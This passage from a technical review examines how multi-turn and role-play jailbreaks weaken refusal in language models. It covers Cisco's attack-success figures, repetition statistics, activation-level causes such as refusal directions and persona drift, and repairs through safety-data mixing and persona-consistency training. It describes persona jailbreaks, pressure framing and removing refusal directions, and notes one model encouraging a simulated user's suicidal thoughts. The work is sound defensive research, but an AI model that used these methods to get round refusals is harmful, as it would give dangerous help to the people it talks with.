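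Cisco's figures show that Grok's multi-turn ASR fell by almost 45 points with reasoning mode on. SC Media and Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* correctly report a decrease, but Infosecurity Magazine reported that the model became much more vulnerable. Reasoning mode is therefore another setting to keep the same before and after training.

Cisco sells products that protect AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that models need outside protection. In its blog post on the study, Cisco says the findings are meant to inform its product AI Defense. This interest is a reason to look closely at how Cisco produced the numbers, though not to dismiss them.

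Cisco's single-turn prompts used techniques such as paraphrase and impersonation instead of direct requests. Cisco chose many of its prompts because they were effective attacks. The most successful single-turn technique had an attack success rate of 37.50%, higher than that of multi-turn role-play. A different mix of techniques could have widened or narrowed the gap between the single-turn and multi-turn averages. Cisco relied on existing labels for which attacks had succeeded and did not recheck them for its report.

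The multi-turn samples were fairly small as well. If the attacks and conversations were split equally among the models, each model faced about 466 attacks in 97 conversations. The 95% interval for GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate is about ±4 points if the attacks were independent, but it could be as wide as ±9 points if attacks in the same conversation tended to succeed or fail together.

Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley explain that Cisco's public leaderboard scores each model by averaging its single-turn and multi-turn resistance. By that formula, the rates in the table would give Nova Micro a score of about 52 and Gemini 3 Pro about 54, although the two models have opposite weaknesses. Sambamoorthy and colleagues also caution that some cloud providers apply filters that testers cannot switch off.

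### What repetition alone can do

A multi-turn test can have a higher attack success rate (ASR) simply because it gives the attacker more tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two ASRs are worth comparing only if they estimate comparable quantities. Their example is a medical study that compares three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one. No statistical test could make that comparison valid. Comparing one attempt at a direct request with ten attempts in a conversation is invalid for the same reason.

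If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Cisco's study had about 4.8 attacks per conversation. The middle column of the next table shows what 4.8 independent attempts at each model's single-turn rate would produce. These figures are calculated and are not Cisco's results.

| Model | One attempt | 4.8 independent attempts | Cisco's multi-turn ASR |
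|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 12% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 62% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 87% | 88.3% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 99% | 30.9% |

For Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok, repetition alone would give almost exactly the multi-turn rate. This does not show that repetition explains Cisco's results, because the calculation gives a rate per conversation and Cisco reports a rate per attack. Cisco describes a multi-turn attack as an interactive attempt in which the attacker can adapt, but does not say how many messages one contains. If an attack is a series of messages, repetition could explain much of the gap, but the right number of attempts is unknown and may not be 4.8. SC Media calls the 6,986 attacks "prompts". If each attack was only one prompt, each multi-turn result comes from a single try, and repetition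 explains none of the gap.

The single-turn and multi-turn tests also used different prompts, which makes their results harder to compare. Extra attempts with the same prompts cannot lower the chance of at least one success, so they cannot explain why attacks on Nova Micro succeeded less often in the multi-turn test. Either the single-turn prompts were harder for that model to resist, or the difference comes from how Cisco counted.

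Even with the right units, using an average rate would usually overstate the effect of repetition. If a model always complies with 3% of requests and never complies with the rest, its average ASR is 3% after one attempt and still 3% after a hundred. The formula works for one request with a known p, but not for the average over many requests with different values of p. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found this difference in jailbreaking data. Success on each prompt followed the formula over repeated attempts, but the average over many prompts generally approached 100% much more slowly because a few prompts had tiny success rates. Llama 3 8B did not follow the same average curve as the other models, so a developer can't use a correction from another model.

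### A halving without a role-play weakness

Repetition matters for judging training because a small change per attempt can become a large one over a conversation. Suppose training lowers a model's refusal rate from 98% to 92% per attempt, in role-play and outside it alike. If every request is equally likely to get through, the chance that the model refuses ten times in a row goes from

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82% to 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 43%.

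The share of conversations without a failure has roughly halved, although the model has no weakness specific to role-play. A developer who compared this with a single-turn baseline would see a fall of 6 points on direct requests and 38 points in conversation, and might wrongly conclude that training had damaged refusal mainly in role-play.

This example also depends on how the failures are spread across requests. In each of the table's three invented cases, the average refusal rate per attempt falls from 98% to 92%.

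| How the failures are spread | Refuses all ten, before | Refuses all ten, after |
|---|---|---|
| All requests are equally likely to get through | 82% | 43% |
| A tenth of requests can get through, and their chance per attempt rises from 20% to 80% | 91% | 90% |
| Requests that can get through have a 20% chance per attempt, and their share rises from 10% to 40% | 91% | 64% |

In the second case, the requests that the model refused unreliably nearly always succeeded within ten attempts even before training, so weakening those refusals further hardly changes the result. The third case is worse because training has weakened refusals that used to be reliable. The developer has to try each request more than once to distinguish these cases.

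### The equal-attempts control

The remedy is to give direct requests as many attempts as the role-play has. If the judge checks ten replies in a role-play conversation, the model has ten chances to comply, since a harmful answer in any of them would count as a failure. The developer therefore makes the same harmful request ten times outside the role-play, each time in a new conversation, and the model passes only if it declines all ten times.

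The invented household assistant, whose refusal rate in role-play fell from 80% to 40%, shows the difference this can make. Suppose each of those conversations had ten chances to comply, and that the assistant is equally likely to comply with every direct request. The first row below uses the assistant's original results on direct requests, and the second uses the rates from the halving example.

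| Direct refusal per attempt | Refuses all ten direct attempts | Refuses throughout the role-play | Extra loss in role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% → 94% | 66% → 54% | 80% → 40% | 27 points |
| 98% → 92% | 82% → 43% | 80% → 40% | 2 points |

In the first row, the extra loss is smaller than the 38 points calculated earlier, but most of those points remain, so the developer has good reason to look for a problem in role-play. In the second row, there is almost no extra loss to explain. The original assistant in the first row also does better in role-play than on ten separate direct requests. This can happen because a model that can see its own earlier refusals may be more likely to refuse again.

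Attempts within a conversation are not independent, because a model may refuse more consistently after refusing once, or comply further after giving a partial answer. The control does not require independence, since the difference between results in the conversation and in the separate attempts shows the net effect of these changes if the requests are otherwise the same.

The developer should measure the ten-attempt rate for direct requests and not calculate it from the average, as the table does for simplicity. More than ten samples per request make the estimate steadier. If a developer draws m responses to one request and c of them are harmful, the chance that ten of those responses, picked at random, contain no harmful one is

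C(m − c, 10) / C(m, 10),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 20 responses and one harmful one, the chance is exactly 50%. The developer averages this figure over all the requests. The same calculation with 1, 2 or 5 in place of 10 shows how quickly refusal weakens with repetition.

If a model gives the same answer each time, as it usually will at a temperature of 0, repeating a request adds no information. The developer then needs several wordings of each request, written before the test and used for both versions of the model. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated 100 harmful prompts, the average attack success rate (ASR) per attempt hardly changed with temperature except at the highest settings, while the success rates of individual prompts became much more varied. A model could therefore look equally safe at two temperatures after one attempt per prompt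 but not after ten.

Repeating the same request would be too weak a control for an adaptive tester, which improves its messages as it goes. The design of Jain and colleagues suggests a better control, in which the tester can read the earlier replies and revise its request, but the model sees each new request without the conversation before it. The tester then has the same number of tries and the same chance to learn as in the ordinary multi-turn test.

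To separate the effect of the role from that of the conversation, the developer needs four conditions.

| | Ten separate attempts | One conversation with ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No role | Direct requests | Multi-turn test without a role |
| Albert's role | Single-turn role-play | Multi-turn role-play |

If training lowers refusal in both role-play cells but not in the other two, the role is the likely cause. If it lowers refusal in both multi-turn cells but not in the single-turn ones, the conversation is the more likely cause. A drop only in multi-turn role-play would suggest that the combination weakens refusal, and a similar drop in all four cells would suggest a general weakening. With 200 requests, the test requires 16,000 responses from the two versions of the model. A developer with less money could use fewer attempts per request, as long as the number is the same in every cell.

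If the judge model wrongly marks 1% of safe responses as harmful, about 10% of entirely safe conversations with ten replies will count as failures. The separate attempts will contain about as many false alarms, so the comparison can still be valid unless the judge makes more mistakes when Albert is speaking.

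## Finding out why refusal fails inside a role

Suppose the tests show that training made the household assistant refuse less often when it plays Albert but hardly changed its refusals otherwise. The developer then knows where refusals fail but still needs to find out why, because a repair that suits one cause may do little for another. At least four causes are possible, and each makes a different prediction.

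*Lost recognition* means that, inside the role, the model's internal activations no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. If this is why refusal fails, the difference in activations should shrink at the point where the model reads the request.

In *recognition without refusal*, the difference is still there but no longer leads the model to decline. It should remain strong at the request and weaken where the model starts its answer. Adding it back there should make the model refuse again.

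*Persona drift* means that the model has moved away from the assistant character in which it learned to refuse. If drift is the cause, refusals should weaken as the model gets further from that character, even in conversations where nobody has assigned it a role. Keeping the model close to the character should restore refusals.

A model is *yielding to pressure* when it complies because the user flatters it, pleads with it or expects its support. If this is why refusal fails inside a role, the refusal rate should fall when a tester adds such pressure to a plain request, and should stay fairly high in a role without pressure.

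These causes can overlap. A model might stop refusing harmful requests because it has drifted away from its assistant character, even though it still detects the harm.

Most of the evidence comes from tests of finished models, which researchers did not train further. It shows how role-play can defeat refusals, but we can only infer from it why a model refuses less often after training on synthetic data. The experiments on user pressure are the exception, because they compare models before and after training.

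### Where the difference between harmful and harmless goes

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* most directly tests whether the model fails to detect the harm or detects it and answers anyway. The researchers took 520 requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, and wrote a harmless counterpart to each with the same topic, grammar and requested format. In the household example, the counterpart to "Where did the parents hide the present?" might be "Where do the parents keep the wrapping paper?" They gave both versions to four models, first plainly and then inside four role-play framings. Both versions use the same role, so comparing the activations they produce removes much of the role's direct effect.

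The researchers recorded activations in two places. One was the request itself. The other was the short marker that opens the model's turn, which is the last thing the model reads before it answers. In each place they subtracted the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. If r is this difference for plain requests and δ is the difference for the same requests in role-play, then

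ρ = (δ · r) / (r · r)

is the share of the plain difference that survives in the role. (The paper adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) In an invented example with only two numbers per activation, let r = (4, 0) and δ = (1, 2). Then ρ = 4/16 = 0.25. The difference is still more than half as long as before, but most of it now points in another direction.

Three of the models refused often enough in role-play to compare the requests they stopped refusing with the requests they still refused. On AdvBench, when the role removed a refusal, ρ was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the answer. When the model refused despite the role, ρ at the start of the answer was 0.26 to 0.30. The pattern was the same on HarmBench, with somewhat higher values. The fourth model, Qwen3-14B, never refused in role-play, so this comparison was not possible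 for it.

These results are evidence against lost recognition, but weaker evidence than they first appear. Harmful and harmless requests contain different words, so their activations would differ somewhat even if the model made no use of the distinction. A high ρ at the request shows that information about the harm is still available there, but not that the model has judged the request harmful. Other work also suggests that models can still recognize harm when they comply. Qin and colleagues (2026), whom the paper cites, observed role-playing models that complied even when they acknowledged the risk in their written reasoning. The fine-tuned models of Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, could still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

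The drop at the start of the answer could also occur because role-play puts more text between the request and the answer, which might dilute any difference. Dilution can't fully explain the drop, because requests that were still refused went through the same framings and had higher scores. But some of those groups were tiny, with Llama-3.1-8B refusing only four or five AdvBench requests in two of the four framings. A low score also doesn't guarantee that refusal will fail, since models still refused with little more than a quarter of the difference left.

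Another worry is that the role-play requests in most of these comparisons lacked the system message. Gemma's chat format doesn't allow system messages, so neither of its conditions had one. Its scores on AdvBench were still 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the start of the answer, so the pattern does not depend on the system message in that model. The pattern also appeared in a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, where one framing raised the rate of harmful answers from 2.5% to 34.2%. Qwen3 gave harmful help with 91.1% of the AdvBench requests in role-play even when it was allowed to reason before answering.

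### Restoring refusal by editing activations

To show that these activations affect refusal, researchers have to change them. According to *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Arditi and colleagues identified a *refusal direction* in 2024, which, like the compliance direction described earlier, is a direction in the model's activations. Removing it weakens refusal, and adding it produces refusal. Later work found several independent refusal directions.

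The role-play researchers used the difference r at the start of the answer in a similar way. For requests that the models had stopped refusing, they added the missing part, r − δ, to the activations at that point. With the best settings, the models then refused all of these requests. When the researchers instead removed the direction of r from plain harmful requests, the models failed to refuse up to 96.8% of them. The prompts stayed the same, so the edits to the activations must have caused these changes in refusal. The figures are probably too high, because the researchers tested the directions on the same requests they had used to compute them.

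They then tested which part of the role-play caused refusals to fail. They split each framing into a persona, a scenario around the request, and instructions for the answer, and tested every combination with the same system-message policy. The table shows averages per request for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B on 457 requests.

| Parts of the role-play present | Refused | Gave harmful help |
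|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 13.9% |
| Persona | 73.3% | 17.7% |
| Scenario | 64.0% | 19.3% |
| Instructions | 64.6% | 26.4% |
| Persona and scenario | 23.6% | 50.5% |
| Persona and instructions | 40.3% | 50.9% |
| Scenario and instructions | 23.7% | 65.8% |
| All three | 4.4% | 80.2% |

The persona alone lowered the refusal rate by less than 5 points. If the effects of the three parts added up, using all of them together would have lowered the rate to about 46%, but it fell to 4.4%. A developer who only tells the model that it is Albert and then sends harmful requests may therefore find almost nothing wrong. When a fuller role-play does get the model to comply, removing one part at a time will show whether the persona contributed much.

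For a stricter test of the edits, the researchers chose their settings on one set of requests and applied them to 258 others. They shifted the activations at the start of the answer towards their average without the scenario. With instructions but no persona, this reduced harmful help by 54.5 points in Llama and 71.7 in Gemma, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 and 87.4 points respectively. This shows that the activations influence refusal, but the edit hardly restored Gemma's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, because it made Gemma refuse nearly everything.

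A narrower edit in Llama seemed more selective. The researchers took three *attention heads*, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another, in one layer and replaced their output with their output for the same request without the scenario. Harmful help fell by 56.2 points, and refusals of harmless requests barely changed. However, before the edit, only 14.3% of the answers to harmless requests in that role-play were useful and the judge model marked 31.4% as harmful, so there was little good behaviour to preserve. Most of the 258 requests had also appeared in earlier stages of the analysis, so this was not a fully independent test.

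Overall, the paper favors the explanation that the model still recognizes harm in role-play but doesn't refuse, over the explanation that it stops recognizing harm. The evidence is fairly strong that information about the harm survives in role-play, and stronger still that activations at the start of the answer can switch refusal on or off. The evidence is much weaker that role-play works by shrinking this particular difference in activations. The researchers leave that question open, and their most effective edits may work through a different mechanism.

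A developer can compute ρ for the model before and after training, using each version's own plain requests as the reference. If training lowers ρ at the request, it has probably damaged recognition. If it lowers ρ only at the start of the answer, the model more likely still recognizes the harm but doesn't refuse. A developer without access to the model's activations can't compute ρ, but can ask the model, while it plays Albert, whether fulfilling a particular request would be harmful, and then make that request in a fresh conversation. A model that says yes and later complies still has the knowledge in some form. This test is crude because answering a question about harm is a different task from deciding whether to help.

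### Measuring distance from the Assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied the character a model is playing rather than the request, using Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote 275 roles, including consultant, jester, ghost and hive, and five system prompts for each, with help from Claude Sonnet 4. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, for a total of 1,200 answers per role, and gave another 1,200 answers as its ordinary self.

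A judge model sorted the answers by whether the model had taken on the role fully, partly or not at all. For each role with at least ten suitable answers, the researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens of those answers. The *Assistant Axis* is then

v = (average for the ordinary Assistant) − (average over the fully played roles).

The dot product of an answer's activation with v gives its position on the axis. A high value means the model is close to its usual assistant character.

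The researchers found nearly the same axis when they looked for the direction along which the roles differed most from one another, which suggests that it isn't just a product of the subtraction. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The main directions were almost identical in the version of Gemma that had only been pretrained. This fits the idea in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* that assistant training selects a character the model could already simulate.

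The researchers next had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 exchanges, with 100 conversations in each of four areas. Help with coding and writing kept the tested models near the Assistant. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them well away from it, although nobody had assigned a role or tried to get around a refusal. In one conversation, Llama drifted so far that it encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

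This drift seems to depend more on the user's latest message than on a gradual build-up over the conversation. The content of that message predicted where the next answer would fall on the axis, with an R² of 0.53 to 0.77, but was a poor predictor of how far the model would move from its previous position (0.10). Practical requests kept the models close to the Assistant, while emotional disclosures and demands for the model to reflect on itself moved them further away. Consistent with this, Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that their models lost their personas fastest in conversations about practical tasks. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, found that activity along the refusal direction in Llama-3-8B kept falling during a role-play conversation, but most of the fall came in the first exchange.

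A developer could make the same harmful request in two conversations, one where Albert has discussed train times and one where he has talked about his loneliness. If the model refuses in the first but not the second, drift is a more likely cause than conversation length.

### Distance, character and harm

Lu and colleagues used two-turn conversations to test whether drift makes harmful answers more likely. The first turn assigned one of the 275 roles and asked an unrelated question, and the second asked one of 440 harmful questions. The further the first answer was from the Assistant, the more often the second answer was harmful. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounted for only about 15% to 27% of the variation between openings. Openings at the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers. Further away, the likelihood of a harmful answer depended heavily on the character.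 An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

To find out whether distance from the Assistant causes harmful answers, the researchers used 1,100 jailbreak prompts that told the models to adopt a harmful persona. These produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the harmful questions alone. Pushing the activations towards the Assistant greatly reduced the harmful answers. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models, because the models usually engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. A developer who measured only the refusal rate would miss most of this improvement, so this test also needs a harmfulness score.

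A constant push affects every answer, including those that need no correction. The researchers therefore developed *activation capping*, which acts only when the model strays too far. At each chosen layer, it changes the activation h to

h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0),

where τ is the lowest position allowed and v is scaled to length 1. Suppose τ is 5. An answer at position 3 gets an extra 2v, which brings it up to 5, and an answer at position 6 stays as it is. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of all the answers they had collected, which was also close to the average for the ordinary Assistant. They applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

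Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% in both models, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. The 60% is a relative decline, so if the starting rates were similar to those above, between a quarter and a third of the jailbreaks would still have worked. The researchers picked the best of many settings using these same tests, so the benefit might be smaller on new prompts.

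Capping gives good evidence that drift contributes to harmful answers in these two models. But keeping a model near the Assistant may make it play Albert poorly, and none of the four tests measured role-play. This matters less for diagnosis than for building a character, because the developer only needs to see whether the model refuses again.

In these experiments a prompt moved the model away from its default, but training on Albert's dialogues may move the default itself. If the developer then computed a new axis from the trained model, Albert could end up at the "Assistant" end, which would hide the drift. It would be better to place both the original and the trained model on the original model's axis. This assumes that training has not changed what the direction means, which the developer can check by seeing whether ordinary roles still fall in roughly the same order. Lu and colleagues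 did not train any models, so it is still unknown whether character data causes the kind of drift they measured.

### Personas that strengthen refusal

The angel and the demon suggest that a persona need not weaken refusal, and that a well-chosen one can strengthen it. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026), giving models a "Safety Monitor" persona raised their refusal rate on JailbreakBench's jailbreak prompts from 53.2% to 70.9%. A very short version of the persona raised it by only 8.9 points, so the level of detail seems to matter.

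This result gives the developer a simple test. If adding a safety persona to the trained model brings refusals back, the model can still refuse, and the problem is that Albert's role as a butler doesn't prompt it to. The result doesn't show whether a butler would refuse more if his description mentioned a strong conscience, because the Safety Monitor's whole job is to look out for danger, while Albert has household duties.

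Two reasoning models in the same study, both trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1, refused none of the harmful prompts under any persona. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which had no safety examples and, in their view, destroyed the safety training of the underlying Qwen and Llama models. They conclude that a persona can only amplify behaviour that survived training. This explanation is plausible and is one of the few links between these experiments and synthetic data, but it rests on the models' known history, not on a controlled comparison. It does not mean that R1's writing is harmful in itself, since R1 also wrote the answers to Olmo's safety prompts.

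Personas can also make a model less accurate. Expert personas lowered the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 71.6% to 68.0% or less, and longer descriptions lowered it more. A developer who adds a persona as a diagnostic shouldn't assume that it can stay in the product.

### Testing for user pressure

If Albert learned from thousands of dialogues to please the family, he might give in to anyone who asks warmly enough. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) tested this kind of failure, though without a role. They took three Qwen3.5 base models, which had not had the usual assistant training, and fine-tuned them on 1,000 sycophantic answers and 1,000 examples from Alpaca, the synthetic dataset described earlier.

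They then sent 296 harmful requests, each once on its own and once with a short addition that used praise, trust, dependence or disappointment to urge the model to comply. Every test was a single message. Some versions had also received a treatment during training meant to limit how much sycophancy they learned. The table gives refusal rates per request.

| Model | Version | Direct | Under pressure |
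|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Before training | 41.9% | 65.2% |
| 2B | After sycophantic training | 41.9% | 57.4% |
| 2B | Same training, sycophancy limited | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| 9B | Before training | 87.2% | 90.9% |
| 9B | After sycophantic training | 78.4% | 65.5% |
| 9B | Same training, sycophancy limited | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| 35B-A3B | Before training | 88.9% | 91.9% |
| 35B-A3B | After sycophantic training | 80.4% | 64.2% |
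| 35B-A3B | Same training, sycophancy limited | 85.8% | 90.5% |

Before training, all three models refused more often under pressure than without it, perhaps because the pleading made the requests look more suspicious. Sycophantic training reversed this in the two larger models. In the largest, refusal fell by 8.5 percentage points on direct requests and by 27.7 under pressure, a difference of about 19 points. The odds of refusal fell by a factor of 1.9 on direct requests and 6.3 under pressure, so the larger drop under pressure isn't just an effect of the percentage scale.

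This experiment is the closest in this section to the four-cell comparison, but it uses pressure instead of multi-turn role-play. It has no control trained only on ordinary answers, so some of the loss may come from training without refusals. That alone would not easily explain why refusal fell so much further under pressure.

If eagerness to please were a general cause of harmful compliance, making a model less sycophantic should also strengthen its direct refusals. To test this, the researchers found a direction v in each model's activations that was more active in sycophantic answers than in independent ones. During fine-tuning, they added βv to each activation in the answers, where β sets the strength. This already pushed the model towards sycophantic answers, so fine-tuning had less need to change the weights to produce them. The researchers stopped adding βv before testing the model.

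The treatment reduced sycophancy but did not reliably increase direct refusal. At one strength, the largest model's share of sycophantic answers fell by 53.5 points, from 86% to 33%, while its direct refusals rose by only 1.7 points. In the smallest model, sycophancy fell by 43 points and direct refusal by 7.1. Direct refusal also fell slightly in the 9B model. Adding random directions sometimes raised direct refusal as much as the treatment did, and making the models more sycophantic hardly changed it. Sycophancy therefore seems a poor explanation for the models' failure to refuse plain requests.

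The results were better under pressure. The versions in the table were all trained with a stronger addition than the ones just described. They regained about 95% of the lost refusals in the largest model and more than half in the 9B model. The 9B result is the clearest sign that pressure was a separate cause, because pressured refusal rose by 14.5 points while direct refusal fell by 1.7. In the 2B model, direct refusal rose by 34 points, about twice as much as pressured refusal, so the treatment must have changed something broader than the model's response to pressure. Wang and colleagues describe the revised training settings as exploratory, and their pressure comparison did not include random directions as a control.

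None of these tests involved a role, so they apply to Albert only by analogy. The analogy is plausible, because the models in *Character as a Latent Variable* that had learned a sycophantic character also complied with many requests framed to appeal to that character. The developer can test the analogy by sending the same requests, with and without pressure, to Albert and to the assistant outside the role. If pressure lowers refusal rates equally in both, the role is probably not the cause.

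### From a pattern to the next test

The developer should start with the tests that need only prompts, since they take little effort and may be enough to identify the cause. Results from activations are more informative but easier to misread. The developer should also run each test on the model from before the synthetic-data training, to check whether it already had the weakness. The table lists only likely causes, because several can produce the same pattern of results.

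| Observed pattern | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal fails both in and out of the role, and a safety persona doesn't restore it | Training has removed much of the ability to refuse | Compare direct refusal with the saved checkpoint, and look for safety examples in the training data |
| A safety persona restores refusal | The model can still refuse, but the role doesn't prompt it to | Measure activations at the request and at the start of the answer |
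| The persona alone does little, but refusal fails once a scenario or answer instructions join it | The combination of parts | Remove one part at a time with the request and system message unchanged |
| The harmful–harmless difference shrinks at the request | Lost recognition | Ask the model, in the role, to sort harmful requests from harmless ones |
| The difference survives at the request but shrinks at the start of the answer | Recognition without refusal | Restore the difference on new requests, and count refusals of harmless ones too |
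| Refusal weakens after emotional or self-reflective conversation but not after practical talk | Persona drift | Cap activations on the original model's Assistant Axis, and score harmfulness as well as refusal |
| Two characters are equally far from the Assistant, but only one gives harmful answers | The character's own traits | Replace it with a kinder character who speaks in the same manner, and check the character data |
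| Refusal falls when the user adds praise or disappointment | Yielding to pressure | Repeat the requests with and without pressure, both in and out of the role |

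## Restoring refusal and testing the repair

If training has weakened a model's refusals, the developer can return to the checkpoint saved before that training and train again with safety examples mixed in, or train the weakened model further. Returning to the checkpoint is usually safer if the developer has the resources to retrain, because it leaves no damage to undo. None of the studies below started with a model that had lost its refusals through persona training, so their results may not carry over to such a model.

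### Mixing in the model's own safety data

The obvious way to protect refusals during fine-tuning is to include some of the examples that originally taught the model to refuse. Few developers release those examples, so in *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) had each model write a replacement set before fine-tuning.

They start with *extraction*. They prompt the model to produce harmful requests in 38 areas, such as theft and privacy violation, and sample 512 for each. The model then answers each request as it normally would.

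*Filtering* removes poor requests. Fang and colleagues measure each request's perplexity with a small model and discard the highest and lowest 5%, which tend to be noisy or trivial. They keep only one of any two requests whose cosine similarity is above 0.85. They also drop any request whose similarity to the name of its area is below 0.5.

*Revision* corrects the model's own unsafe answers. A judge model called WildGuard flags these answers, usually fewer than a tenth of the total. For each one, the researchers tell the model that the request is harmful, ask it to refuse, and replace the original answer with this refusal.

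They then mix the safety examples into the new training data. If r is the safety examples' share of the mixture, training in effect lowers

(loss on the new task) + λ × (loss on the safety examples), where λ = r / (1 − r).

With r at 0.1, the share they recommend, λ is about 0.11. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses to four sets of harmful requests. Every row except the first is an average over five separate fine-tuning tasks, including school mathematics and medical questions. BeaverTails and Aegis are public safety datasets.

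| Training | OLMo 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.60% | 3.73% | 12.39% | 37.25% |
| No safety data | 0.95% | 6.28% | 16.41% | 45.54% |
| With BeaverTails | 14.01% | 31.60% | 42.21% | 43.42% |
| With Aegis | 2.53% | 3.62% | 11.78% | 12.81% |
| With GR-SAP data | 0.50% | 0.58% | 10.70% | 13.68% |

Three of the models were much more harmful when trained with BeaverTails than with no safety data, even though Fang and colleagues had removed the answers labelled unsafe. Developers should therefore test a public safety dataset on a small scale before relying on it.

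The paper argues that a model's own data can stand in for the original safety data. Its argument uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) ),

which is zero when two probability distributions P and Q are the same and grows as they differ. The divergence between the original and the replacement data equals the divergence between their requests plus the average divergence between their answers to the same request. If safety training worked, the model's answers should be close to the ones it learned from, which would make the second part small.

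This argument doesn't explain the results for Llama. Mixing in Llama's unrevised answers lowered the rate of harmful responses only from 6.28% to 5.91%, and leaving out the unsafe answers lowered it to 4.99%. Replacing the unsafe answers with refusals lowered it to 0.58%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the examples whose answers had been changed. The researchers also raised the share of these corrected examples to as much as half of the safety examples, so some of the gain may come from their extra weight.

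OLMo 2's developers released its safety data, so the replacement data can be compared directly with the original. With the original data, 0.60% of the model's responses were harmful, compared with 0.50% with the replacement, but OLMo had lost so little safety in fine-tuning that there was little to restore.

Accuracy on the new tasks mostly stayed within a point of ordinary fine-tuning, but Mistral lost about 9 points on one language task, where its results varied widely between runs, and 4 on medical questions. More safety data did not always help. After mathematics training, Llama's harmful responses to one set of adversarial requests rose from 0.86% to 8.07% when the safety share went from 10% to 30%. Fang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. They also used WildGuard both to select the answers to revise and to score the final tests, so a second judge would be a useful check.

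All of these tests used single messages. This matters for persona training because Zhao and colleagues found that adding general safety examples to role-play data increased refusals of direct requests but not of role-play jailbreaks. A developer could adapt GR-SAP by having the saved checkpoint write its revised refusals as Albert. Nobody has tested this, but it seems sensible because generating the data took only about 13 minutes on one processor.

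### Making refusal independent of the character

Developers were already training models on machine-written attacks in 2024. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan and colleagues used synthetic adversarial examples to cut the success rate of one attack from 14% to 0%. This shows that a model can learn to resist a particular attack, but a repair for role-play also has to work for characters absent from the training data.

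Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, tried to achieve this by training models to treat a harmful request the same way with or without a persona. They first ran an automated search for character descriptions that made the model comply with harmful requests, and kept 100 varied ones for training. They then lowered the sum of three losses:

L = L_DPO + 0.1 × L_SFT + L_consistency.

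The first is the preference loss described earlier, applied to 10,000 pairs of safe and harmful answers with a persona and 10,000 without one. The second is ordinary fine-tuning on 15,000 harmless examples, to limit refusals of harmless requests. Qwen3-Max, a large Chinese model, rewrote a third of the answers in these examples in random personas, so that the model being trained would not learn to treat every persona as a sign of danger.

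The third loss is new. For a harmful request q and a persona p, it is

L_consistency = D( π(· | q) ‖ π(· | p, q) ),

the divergence between the model's answers without the persona and with it. The researchers hold the answers without the persona fixed while computing this loss. Otherwise the model could also lower it by becoming less safe without a persona.

The table shows averages over several test collections. The personas in the first row were not used in training. The researchers had developed them from personality-type descriptions, using a different search method and target model.

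| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B, before | After | Llama-3.1-8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR), new personas | 60.1% | 5.4% | 30.2% | 5.2% |
| ASR, no added persona | 24.4% | 11.5% | 10.2% | 3.6% |
| Harmless requests refused | 5.4% | 9.1% | 12.8% | 17.9% |
| General ability | 65.0% | 62.9% | 60.1% | 60.0% |

This is good evidence that the repair extends to unfamiliar characters, but the consistency loss accounts for only a small part of the improvement. Without that loss, the ASR with new personas was 9.9% for Qwen and 7.2% for Llama. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 12.2% and 7.5%, but also made Qwen refuse 19.7% of harmless requests. The full method caused much less over-refusal than ordinary fine-tuning in Qwen, but slightly more in Llama.

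Preference training alone left Qwen's ASR at 44.7%. Work by Wang, Chen and colleagues on preference pairs may explain why. In the persona pairs, the model being trained wrote the rejected answer, and the preferred answer usually came from another source. The model could therefore have learned to recognise the writer, though Li and colleagues did not test this.

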